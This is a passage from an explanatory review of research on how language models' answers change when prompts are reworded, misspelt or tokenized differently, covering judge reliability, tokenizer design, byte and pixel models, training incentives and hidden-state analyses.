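In the same example, reordering the sentence leads the model to diagnose pulmonary oedema, which is wrong. Such errors would be alarming if they were common, and Alkaeed warns of incorrect dosages and invented medications, but the study measured much milder effects. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama3, ClinicalBERT, BioLlama3 and BioBERT on 100 samples from MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions. The response rate fell from 98–99% with the original prompts to about 96% after changes of vocabulary and 93–95% after changes of sentence structure.

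It's also unclear what this rate counts. Alkaeed defines it as the share of valid responses, but in the example above, the wrong diagnosis counts as a failure, as it would in a measure of accuracy. The values include 99.23%, which can't be a share of exactly 100 responses. Two of the models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, are encoders that people normally use to classify text rather than write it. The study is reasonable evidence that rewording can somewhat harm medical answers from older models, but it is too weak to show how often rewording changes medical advice, and it doesn't test current models.

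### Sensitivity in the judges themselves

If language models are sensitive to wording, a language model that marks answers may be too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using Claude 3 Opus to write four paraphrases of each judging prompt. For example, "Is the response understandable?" became "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" Human raters scored the equivalence of the reworded tasks at 76 out of 100 on average, which is high but allows for some real differences.

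GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B judged the same texts under every wording, at a temperature close to zero. Agreement (kappa) was 0.89 between repeated runs of an identical prompt. Between different wordings it averaged 0.40 in the table of results by task and model, although the headline figure is 0.24. Human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, so rewording affected the models far more than it affected people, even by the higher figure. Random sampling reduced the models' agreement about as much as rewording did, to 0.39 between repeated runs of one prompt at a temperature of 0.7.

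This weakens Hua and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because their judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts. On yes-or-no tasks, Subasic and colleagues found that the default prompt matched the majority verdict of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. They stress that kappa was also low on these tasks, but kappa can be low whenever nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose two wordings each lead to a "yes" for 95% of the texts, and their verdicts differ on 6%. They agree on 94%, but random verdicts in the same proportions would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, even though only 6% of the verdicts differ.

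Subasic and colleagues also report that raw overlap between verdicts on yes-or-no tasks was only 32%, which doesn't quite fit with their other results. If that figure means agreement among all five wordings, the other four wordings must have disagreed with the majority much more often than the default wording did.

Marks on a scale are a bigger problem. When the judges compared answers with a reference and marked them from 1 to 5 for correctness, kappa averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120B. Rewording the judge's instructions could also change which model ranked first. On SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, models changed rank in 43% of the comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o moved between first and third place out of four. On one of the dialogue tests, the ranking never changed. Each ranking used only 100 samples per task, so models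 of similar ability could easily swap places.

Subasic and colleagues suggest that newer judges have the same weakness, but their evidence is thin. They found low agreement between GPT-4o's and GPT-5.1's scores on summaries. This shows that the two models disagree with each other, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 changes its own verdict after a rewording.

Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instructions fixed, so a judge's sensitivity to its instructions would not by itself create differences between templates. If the chosen wording made the judge too lenient, though, it might hide some differences. The choice of judge can also affect the measured variation. For Gemini 2.0 Flash's own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 0.020 with Gemini as the judge and 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini.

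The human annotations are better evidence that the judge is reliable. Their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.92 overall. On NarrativeQA it was only 0.67, but the annotators' agreement with one another was just 0.69. The judge is probably good enough to support the objection for questions with a definite short answer, but human judgments are a less certain standard when the answer can take many forms.

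The repeated runs are also a reason for some caution about the 27% of questions that changed between right and wrong. With the same prompt and a temperature near zero, the judges in Subasic and colleagues' tests gave identical scores only about 90% of the time, which the researchers attribute to small numerical differences in computation. Some random variation may also remain in Hua and colleagues' answers despite greedy decoding, and trying each question twelve times makes even a rare random change more likely to appear.

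### Tasks that a program can check

Some tasks can be scored with almost no judgment. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) included two of these among its six tasks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the researchers compared only the final number with the correct one. IFEval consists of writing requests with conditions that a program can check, such as using two bullet points or including a certain word three times. An output passes only if it meets every condition. The other four were classification tasks.

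Hua and colleagues reworded the template and kept the question fixed, whereas Otmakhova and colleagues edited the test items themselves. They used GPT-4o to make about 100 edited items for each kind of edit. The generation tasks had thirteen kinds, including typos, changes of capitalization, synonyms, passive sentences, casual style and Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. They then rejected edits that made a task unsolvable and checked whether the right answer had changed.

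Their score is the percentage of items on which correctness differs between the original and the edited version:

U = (100 / N) · sum of |mᵢ − oᵢ| over the N items

Here oᵢ is 1 if the output for the original item is correct and 0 if it isn't, and mᵢ is defined the same way for the edited item. A wrong answer that becomes right counts as much as a right answer that becomes wrong.

The table below separates negation from the average of the other twelve kinds of edit, because some negation edits change the right answer. Suppose a problem says that Ben has twelve apples and gives away three. If the edited version says that he did not give them away, the answer changes from nine to twelve, and a model that still answers nine is insensitive to meaning, not brittle. Other negation edits, such as replacing "afraid" with "not unafraid", barely change the meaning, and a model that changes its answer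 in response is brittle. The negation score therefore mixes two opposite faults.

| Model | GSM8K, other edits | GSM8K, negation | IFEval, other edits | IFEval, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 15% | 9.7% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.7% | 15% | 7.1% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.4% | 18% | 11.2% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 7% | 7.6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.4% | 9% | 11.4% | 23% |

On average, the other edits changed correctness in only about 2% of cases on the mathematics problems and about 9% on the writing requests. One likely reason is that IFEval's conditions concern the form of the output, so a change in wording or layout can break one of them. A mathematics problem has one final number, which the model can reach with many different wordings. Otmakhova and colleagues also found that models sometimes mistook the capitalization of an instruction for a direction about how to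 capitalize their output.

The score doesn't account for differences between repeated runs on the same input, so part of the 9% may be chance. Chance should affect every kind of edit equally, and typos changed correctness in 5.8% of IFEval cases on average, so chance probably explains at most about 5.8 points of the 9%. Over a third of the 9% therefore looks like a real effect of the editing. On GSM8K, typos changed correctness in 0.8% of cases on average.

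Fluent edits generally did more harm than misspellings. On GSM8K, a casual style changed correctness in 4.0% of cases and Singlish in 3.0%. On IFEval, the figures were 11.0% and 12.8%. The gap was larger in coreference, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. Turning an active sentence into a passive one changed correctness in 26% of cases for GPT-4o, 16% for Claude 3.5 and 9.5% for GPT-5. For typos, the figures were 5%, 2% and 7%, respectively.

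Changes of style or dialect did more harm than typos, which is hard to explain if brittleness is a failure to cope with damaged text. But the comparison doesn't hold the amount of editing constant. A typo alters one word, while a change of style or dialect can alter a whole sentence, so some of the extra harm may come from making more changes. Individual figures are also imprecise, since with 100 items per test the difference between 1% and 4% is three items.

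Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that larger models become more robust only to superficial edits. Their evidence comes from three sizes of Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, where negation changed correctness in 22% of cases for the 8B model, 17% for the 70B model and 18% for the 405B model. For the other twelve kinds of edit, the average fell from about 10% to 3% and then rose slightly to 4%. Among these, synonyms and other word substitutions fell from 12% to 1% and then rose to 5%, while style changes fell from 16% to 6% and stayed there. Neither kind of edit is much more superficial than a change from active to passive. Their conclusion therefore rests mostly on negation, where the model often has to change its answer to stay correct.

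*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger models and those with supervised fine-tuning were less sensitive to prompt changes. Sensitivity was also lower when the prompt contained worked examples. The paper measured changes in how parts of the prompt interact inside the model, not changes in correctness, so it doesn't show how many answers would have changed.

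The benefits of step-by-step reasoning were also uneven. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which both reason before answering, were the steadiest of the five models on GSM8K, but DeepSeek R1 was the least steady on IFEval. Otmakhova and colleagues also told GPT-5 that someone had modified the text and how, but this brought no consistent improvement.

### Rewording decisions put to newer models

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between helping a person or animal in little danger and saving an object in much greater danger. In one question, a spaniel in a waterproof coat and a watercolour painting are both out in the rain, and the model has to say which it would bring under cover first and why. In an appendix, the researchers tested whether the results for models from 2026 depended on phrasing. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword all 285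 questions and kept the 262 rewordings that passed a check by two other models for changes to the meaning or the task.

After rewording, the share of answers that put the living subject first went from 14.7% to 11.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 17.4% to 19.5% for GLM 5.3 Flash, and from 16.7% to 15.7% for Kimi K3. The 95% confidence interval for each change includes zero. Jev 1.13 chooses between given options instead of writing free text, and its rate fell from 78.6% to 73.0%. The interval for that change also includes zero, but it runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so the test could have missed a substantial effect.

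These four systems do seem to respond to a question's content. In ten other questions where the person or animal faced the greater danger, they chose the person or animal in 95% to 100% of their answers.

Opposite changes on different questions would cancel out in the overall rates, which seriously limits the comparison. GLM 5.3 Flash put the subject first at least once in four runs on 105 of the 262 questions before rewording and on 105 after, but these may not be the same questions. Li and colleagues tried only one rewording per question, so they could not look for a worst case, and they accept that other rewordings could have an effect. They also used different models to label the free-text answers to the original and reworded questions, which might hide or create a small difference.

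DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each answered every question four times with the original wording. On more than a third of the questions, each model gave both choices at least once. If someone reworded one of these questions and got the opposite choice, they would have little reason to blame the new wording.

Hua and colleagues' objection weakens the most dramatic claims. A gap of tens of accuracy points between templates is poor evidence of brittleness unless the scorer can recognise a correct answer in every form the templates lead to. There is still a smaller kind of brittleness that scoring doesn't explain. Some individual answers change between right and wrong even when people do the marking, particularly on hard questions, and edits to a detailed writing request can make a model break conditions it would otherwise have met. It is much less certain how far rewording changes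 the content of long, open-ended answers, because Li and colleagues recorded only one choice from each answer, and a model judge that marks whole texts on a scale may be more sensitive to wording than the model it is judging.

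## Why models depend on spelling and familiar wording

A tokenizer converts the user's text into tokens before the text generator receives it, and may split two nearly identical strings into quite different tokens. Training then teaches the model to use any detail of those tokens that helps it predict the next one, even if the detail is irrelevant to what the user wants. Tokenization matters mostly for changes of spelling, capitals and spaces, but training can also make the model's output change when a user rewords a prompt fluently.

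### How one letter changes several tokens

Most current models use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The algorithm starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text (one per English letter). It merges the pair that most often occurs side by side into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats, so common words end up as single tokens. The tokenizer later applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so a misspelling can block a merge and leave a word in pieces.

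Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, show what several real tokenizers do when someone types "doctro" for "doctor":

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

A reader can see that two letters in "doctor" have been swapped, but a model that uses Llama 3.2's tokenizer receives three tokens unrelated to medicine instead of the usual token for "doctor".

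Capital letters and spaces also change how a tokenizer splits a word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", but "STRAWBERRY" into "ST", "RAW", "B" and "ERRY". A space before the word changes the split again. A handful of such variants uses 22 different tokens, and the model has to learn from data that the variants all spell the same word.

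Some of the pieces are also rare. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", normally one token, which becomes "ass" and "sembly" if someone types a third s. The algorithm added "sembly" to the vocabulary as a step toward building a longer token. That longer token then replaced "sembly" nearly everywhere, so "sembly" hardly ever appeared alone in training and the model had little chance to learn a useful vector for it.

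In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured the effect across five families of tokenizer. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. They also measured how much such changes shifted language models' next-token probabilities, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 0.69. The divergence averaged 0.30 when they replaced 10% of the characters and 0.17 when they deleted 10% of the words.

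A text with errors in 10% of its characters, which is more than most users make, has about four times as many damaged words as a text with errors in 10% of its words. If each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵).

Tao and colleagues also found that the number of changed tokens only partly explains the effect. When a word edit and a character edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edit moved the model's internal representation about three times as far. Models must therefore recover some of the original word from its pieces.

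### The same text in unusual tokens

A typo changes both the text and the tokens, so testing with typos can't show how much harm comes from the tokens alone. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by keeping the text the same and splitting it into tokens in ways the tokenizer never would, such as " c" and "at" instead of " cat". Users can't cause such splits by typing. The researchers split the whole prompt either at random or into single characters, and tested three instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks.

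*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages with six tasks. The table shows the average share of normal performance that each model lost.

| Model | Tests | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 7% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 12% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-7B | English | 27% | 38% |
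| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 languages | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages | 11% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 languages | 10% | 21% |

These losses are small given that every word in the prompt may be split into pieces, whereas a typo splits only one. Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many tokens, while English was comparatively stable. All of the models are small, and in the English tests the more accurate ones lost less, so the largest current models may well lose less too.

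Zheng and colleagues then found that Llama-3.1-8B could recognise words they had split unusually but couldn't reliably tell that the words were spelt correctly. When asked to repeat the words and correct any typos, the model repeated 92% of them correctly. But when shown an oddly split word alongside a real misspelling of it and asked which was misspelt, it chose correctly only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

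The way a tokenizer splits numbers matters a great deal. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead ("1", "000", "000"), accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Commas also group digits from the right, so the same sum might come out right with commas and wrong without them, although the researchers didn't test this.

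### Reading bytes or images instead

If subword pieces are the problem, one solution is a model that reads text as bytes. ByT5, which Xue and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with a vocabulary of 259 entries. The typo "doctro" then contains the same six bytes as "doctor", with the last two swapped, and all of them are common in the training data.

The disadvantage of using bytes instead of subword tokens is that the input becomes much longer. *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022) notes that examples from a common entailment dataset usually need 128 subword tokens but more than 1,000 bytes. A transformer compares every position with every other, so an input eight times as long needs about 64 times as many comparisons.

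The Byte Latent Transformer reduces this cost by grouping bytes into patches, as *KazByte* (2026) explains. A small model first reads the text and estimates how uncertain the next byte is, using the entropy

H(xᵢ) = −sum over all 256 byte values v of p(xᵢ = v | earlier bytes) · log p(xᵢ = v | earlier bytes)

A new patch begins wherever H exceeds a threshold. The first letter of a word is usually hard to predict, so it tends to start a patch, while the end of "breakfast" is easy to predict and can stay in the same patch as the letters before it. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into a vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes. A typo may still shift the patch boundaries because it makes the text less predictable, but the encoder builds each vector from the bytes inside the patch.

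*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) tested the design on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, after damaging the text in five ways, such as deleting 10% of the characters or putting letters in random upper and lower case. The accuracy of a token-based Llama 3 model trained on the same amount of data fell from 79.1% to 56.9%. The byte model's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 65.1%, the average of its five separate results. The paper's table lists this average as 64.3%, which is probably an error, because 65.1% also fits the 8-point advantage that the paper claims. Llama 3.1, a token-based model trained on about 16 times as much data, scored the same 64.3%. Training on more data therefore improved robustness nearly as much as changing the encoding did, but the byte model and Llama 3.1 both still lost more than 15 points.

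Tao and colleagues found a similar benefit for CANINE, a model that reads single characters. It produces vectors for comparing sentences and doesn't generate text. When 10% of the characters were replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its normal score, while three subword models they trained the same way kept 49% to 55%.

The results of Altıntaş and colleagues are less favourable. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, identical except for the tokenizer, and asked them easy questions, such as the capital of France, in many altered forms. The model that used ByT5's byte tokenizer lost 6% of its accuracy when questions contained English spelling mistakes, compared with an average of 14% across all the models. But it lost 17% with random typos, slightly more than the average of 15%. Over all types of alteration, it lost 22%, compared with an average of 24%.

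TokenMonster was the most robust tokenizer, at 17%. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it tokenizes a word more consistently, for instance with and without a leading space. It also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, 76% against an average of 84%.

These comparisons use only 40 basic questions in each language, plus 64 in mathematics and science. The researchers also scored the answers by log-likelihood, which Hua and colleagues say exaggerates brittleness, so small differences between tokenizers deserve little weight.

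Byte models also still need a lot of computation. *Byte Language Models* (2026) found that they did better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. In *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) consider the main obstacle to using byte models to be that they generate text slowly, one byte at a time. They speed up generation by drafting several bytes at once.

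Rabe and colleagues propose a compromise that needs less compute. They keep the tokens but add vectors for each token's first 16 bytes to its usual vector. This raised accuracy at counting the letters in a word from 12.6% to 27.4%. It should also make the vectors for "doctor" and "doct" more similar, but they didn't test misspelt prompts.

Other researchers have replaced tokens with images of text. In *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) drew each source sentence as an image, moved a window across it, and converted the contents of each window into a vector for a translation model. They scrambled characters in German sentences and translated the sentences into English. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, the image-based system scored 25.9 and a subword system scored 1.9.

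*Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a general language model called PIXEL, which learns by filling in missing parts of an image of text. PIXEL was less sensitive to spelling attacks than BERT, a comparable token-based model, but it was somewhat weaker on ordinary English tasks and doesn't write text. Images have an advantage even over bytes when characters look alike. The Cyrillic letter "о" looks just like the Latin "o" but has different bytes, so swapping them changes the input to a byte model but not to an image model.

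None of these encodings helps much with paraphrases. Wahle gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which have no words in common. Their bytes and images are almost completely different. A model can connect them only if it has learned what they mean, which is no easier from bytes than from tokens. In the TokSuite experiment, when the questions were worded like terse web searches, the byte model lost 40% of its accuracy and the average model lost 38%.

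Some spelling errors can cause wrong answers without splitting a word into unfamiliar tokens. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made 6 of the 14 models answer incorrectly, although both words are familiar tokens.

The tests by Otmakhova and colleagues also suggest that tokenization explains only a small part of why stronger models are brittle. On mathematics problems, typos did less harm than a switch to casual style, which may include some unusual spellings but consists mostly of ordinary tokens.

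### Why training rewards attention to wording

Training on next tokens gives a model a reason to respond to wording even when every token is familiar. Suppose that questions about a subject appear in the training data half the time in careful prose and half the time in sloppy prose, and that correct answers follow 90% of the careful questions but only 60% of the sloppy ones. These numbers are made up, but some such difference is likely, since the two styles come from different websites and writers. A model that ignores style can do no better than predict a correct answer 75% of the time. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually followed, is then

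−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 ≈ 0.56

A model that uses the style can predict 90% in one case and 60% in the other, which gives an average loss of about 0.50. Training therefore favours the model that gives the two questions different answers, even though both people wanted the same thing. Wording does help to predict what comes next, so this isn't a failure to learn from the data.

Zheng and colleagues gave prompts split into single characters to base models, which have only had next-token training. One prompt asked for a recipe, and the reply began "I aam glade tio hear". The base model of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat oddly split words about as well as the instruction-tuned one (91% against 92%), so it presumably recognised most of the prompt. According to the researchers, the base model treated the prompt as misspelt text and continued in the same style, as a good predictor of such text should.

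Instruction tuning removed most of this behaviour. In a smaller model, the improvement depended on a template that marks where the user's text ends and the reply begins. With the template, 79% of the words in the replies were common English words, compared with 7% when the researchers trained the model without it. A chat assistant is therefore unlikely to answer typos with typos, but the user's wording may still affect the content of the reply.

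Familiarity can also matter apart from style. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, proposed that prompts work better when the model finds their language more predictable. They measured this by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · sum of ln p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) over the n tokens)

Perplexity measures how unfamiliar a prompt's wording is to a model. If the model gives every token in the prompt a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. In one study, researchers collected many paraphrased prompts for each task and found that, on most tasks, prompts with lower perplexity tended to produce higher accuracy. They could also improve on hand-written prompts by generating paraphrases automatically and keeping those with the lowest perplexity.

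This is a correlation, and prompts with low perplexity may simply be clearer. An awkward or ambiguous instruction would be harder to predict and harder to follow, for people as well. The models tested were from the OPT and BLOOM families and had little or no training to follow instructions, so the relationship may be weaker in current chat assistants.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) also examined the probability of the output. One of its tasks was to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one, even though the decoding rule was the same. The probability of the input affected performance on some tasks too, but generally less.

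Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

p(answer | input) ∝ p(input | answer) · p(answer)

A perfect decoder would rule out every wrong answer, so it wouldn't matter how common the right answer was. But suppose a model decodes imperfectly and has to choose between "the guests liked the fennel" and "the guests liked the dinner". If the coded letters are 3 times as likely under "fennel" as under "dinner", but "dinner" is 20 times as common in such sentences, the model will give "dinner" a probability of 20/23, or about 87%.

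Rewording a question doesn't change how common the right answer is, so output probability can't cause brittleness by itself, but it can determine where brittleness appears. If a clearer wording favoured "fennel" by 30 to 1, "fennel" would win with a probability of 60%. If "fennel" had been the more common word, both wordings would have led to it. Rewording should therefore reduce accuracy most when the right answer is one that people rarely write.

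In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated some of these tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall, especially on unusual versions of common tasks. Reasoning reduced the effect of probability but did not remove it, since o1 was still more accurate and used fewer reasoning tokens when the output was probable. Because o1 is now two years old, these results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

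### What low sensitivity does and does not guarantee

There is also a theoretical argument that seems to point the other way. It says that transformers prefer functions whose output depends little on any single input symbol. Take a function f that reads a string of n zeros and ones and returns 0 or 1. Its sensitivity at a string x is

s(f, x) = number of positions at which changing one symbol of x changes f(x)

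and its average sensitivity is the mean of this over all strings of length n.

Parity has the highest possible sensitivity. It returns 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, so 10110 gives 1 and 10100 gives 0. Changing any symbol reverses the answer, so every string of length n has sensitivity n. Majority, which returns the more common symbol, is much less sensitive, because a single change affects the answer only when the count is close. For strings of five symbols, the average sensitivity of majority is 1.875, compared with 5 for parity.

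*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why parity is difficult for transformers to learn. Roughly speaking, if a transformer spreads its attention evenly over n symbols, changing one symbol moves the average by only about 1/n. Later layers have to use that small change to reverse the output, which takes larger or more exact weights as n grows. Suitable weights exist, but Hahn and Rofin prove that small changes to them ruin the function. Training is therefore unlikely to find them for long inputs. A model that writes down a running tally can avoid the problem, because each step then depends only on the previous tally and one new symbol.

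*Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested the tendency by randomly changing a single part of an input, such as a token of text or a patch of an image. Transformers changed their predictions less often than other kinds of network, including recurrent ones. Lower sensitivity was also associated with greater robustness to corrupted images.

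A model can have low average sensitivity and still be severely brittle, so transformers are not necessarily robust to rewording. A function that returns the first symbol of its input has an average sensitivity of 1 at any input length, which is lower than that of the majority function for inputs of three or more symbols. Yet changing the first symbol always changes the answer. Similarly, a model whose verdict on a hotel depended entirely on whether the prompt began with "Please" would have very low average sensitivity, but rewriting the request to be more polite could reverse the verdict.

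A paraphrase also changes many symbols at once, whereas the theory concerns one change at a time. A function that barely responds to any single change can respond strongly to twenty together, as majority does if enough of the changes go in the same direction. Tao and colleagues found that even a typo may alter three or four tokens.

Low sensitivity can also cause errors. Adding "not" to "The drug is safe for children" inserts only one word, but it should reverse a model's answer about whether the drug is safe. A model that ignored the word would be less sensitive in Hahn and Rofin's sense but would give the wrong answer. Their theory counts changed symbols regardless of meaning, so the same bias that helps a model ignore a stray letter could make it overlook a negation.

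## How a small internal difference becomes a different text

A rewording can affect the next token only through the hidden state of the prompt's last token, and the change in that state has to shift the candidates' scores enough for the generator to pick a different one. The distance between two prompts' hidden states is a poor guide to how much the output will change, which depends more on how close the top candidates' scores are. One recent explanation of brittleness nevertheless attributes it to equivalent prompts having hidden states that are far apart.

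### A limit on the change in probability

Liu and Chu treat everything above a chosen layer as a function. It takes a hidden state h, a vector of D numbers, and returns ln p(y | h), the log probability of a particular next token y. If two equivalent prompts have hidden states h₀ and h₁, the difference between ln p(y | h₀) and ln p(y | h₁) measures the effect of the rewording.

The gradient, written ∇ ln p(y | h₀), is a list of D slopes, one for each number in h₀. Each slope gives the rate at which the log probability would change if only that number increased. To estimate the total change, multiply each slope by the difference between the two prompts in that number, then add up the results. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

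ln p(y | h₁) − ln p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ ln p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

It leaves out how the slopes change between h₀ and h₁. The resulting error shrinks with the square of the distance between the two vectors, so it hardly matters when they are very close.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the right-hand side can't be larger than the lengths of its two vectors multiplied together. To the same approximation, then,

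|ln p(y | h₁) − ln p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ ln p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the two hidden states are close enough together, both prompts must give y nearly the same probability.

The limit can be much higher than the actual change. Suppose h has only two numbers, with slopes 0.3 and −0.1, and the prompts differ by 1 in the first number and 3 in the second. The estimated change is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0, but the limit is √0.1 × √10 = 1. The rewording has moved the hidden state a long way in a direction that has no effect on y.

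Liu and Chu used their twelve templates to test eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 4 billion parameters. In the four multiple-choice datasets, y was the letter of the correct option. In Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, y was the last token of the reference answer.

In Llama3.2-3B, the slopes were steepest in the early layers and flattened later, while the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70. The product of slope and distance rose through the layers in every model and dataset. Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier, in which pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. They conclude that language models disperse equivalent prompts instead of clustering them. A model therefore has to learn each wording separately, and it may not learn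 them all equally well.

### Why distance is a poor explanation

The actual change can exceed the formula's limit when the hidden states are far apart. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and h is a single number, the first token's score minus the second's. When h is 0, each token has a probability of 50% and the slope of the first token's log probability is 0.5. If a rewording lowers h by 5, the formula gives a limit of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, but the log probability falls by 4.3, because the slope gets steeper as the token becomes less likely. A true upper limit would have to use the steepest slope anywhere between h₀ and h₁. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their linear approximation may introduce errors.

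It's also unclear whether 70 is a large distance. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to a length of 1 before measuring. They can't have done this for the language models, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. Each block of a transformer adds to the hidden state, which usually makes it longer. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 apart if both have length 1 and 67 apart if both have length 150, so a distance of 70 may mean only that the vectors are long.

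Longer vectors can't explain the whole result, though, because Llama models rescale the final hidden state to a standard length before scoring the tokens. If the vectors had only grown longer, the slopes would have flattened in proportion and the product would have stayed the same, but it rose.

A more likely reason is that the last token's vector starts with information about that token alone and picks up information about the rest of the prompt layer by layer. If two prompts both end in "Answer:", their last-token vectors start out nearly identical and almost inevitably move apart. This would happen in any model that uses the whole prompt, even one that isn't brittle. To show that equivalent prompts are unusually far apart, one would have to compare them with prompts that contain different questions. The image classifier is also an imperfect contrast, because its distances rose again in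 the last of its four stages.

Even a correct limit would only be the most the probability could change. Llama3.2-3B's hidden states have about 3,000 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. If rewordings moved the hidden state in random directions, the actual change would usually be around 2% of the limit. Real rewordings aren't random, but the probability could still barely change even when the limit is high.

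Liu and Chu also ran an experiment to test whether distance between hidden states causes sensitivity. For pairs of equivalent prompts, they replaced one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with the other's and let the remaining layers run as usual. With Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct option normally differed by 2.49 between equivalent prompts, which is a factor of about 12. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way up the network reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway up to 1.06, and three quarters of the way up to 0.73. All eleven models showed the same pattern on all four multiple-choice datasets.

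This result, which they take as proof that distance has a causal role, was close to inevitable. After the replacement, the model computes its answer partly from the other prompt, so the two outputs have to become more alike. Making the replacement after the last block would remove the difference completely in any transformer. The same procedure would also make the outputs for two different questions more alike, and at least one of the answers would then probably be wrong. The experiment confirms that wording affects the output through these vectors, which the design of a transformer already guarantees, but it doesn't show that the distance between them determines how large the effect is.

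A factor of 12 may also be less serious than it sounds, because Hua and colleagues' objection to log-likelihood scoring applies here too. Some of the twelve templates include no request for a letter, so the probabilities of all four letters may fall together while the model's choice of option stays the same.

Some evidence links the limit to behaviour. Within each family, models with a higher average limit also had a higher PromptSensiScore, which measures how often correctness changes between templates. But each family had only two or three models, and they differed mainly in size, so anything else that varies with size could produce the same correlation.

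*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned or chat versions, measuring how far small template changes moved the final hidden states. The tuned version moved less in 9 of the 15 pairs by distance and in 7 by cosine similarity, about what chance would give. But nearly all the tuned models were less sensitive by the paper's own measure. Raw distance also depends heavily on the length of the hidden-state vectors. Mixtral-8x7B's hidden states were 139 apart with a cosine similarity of 0.965, while Llama-2-13B's were only 17 apart with a slightly lower similarity of 0.942.

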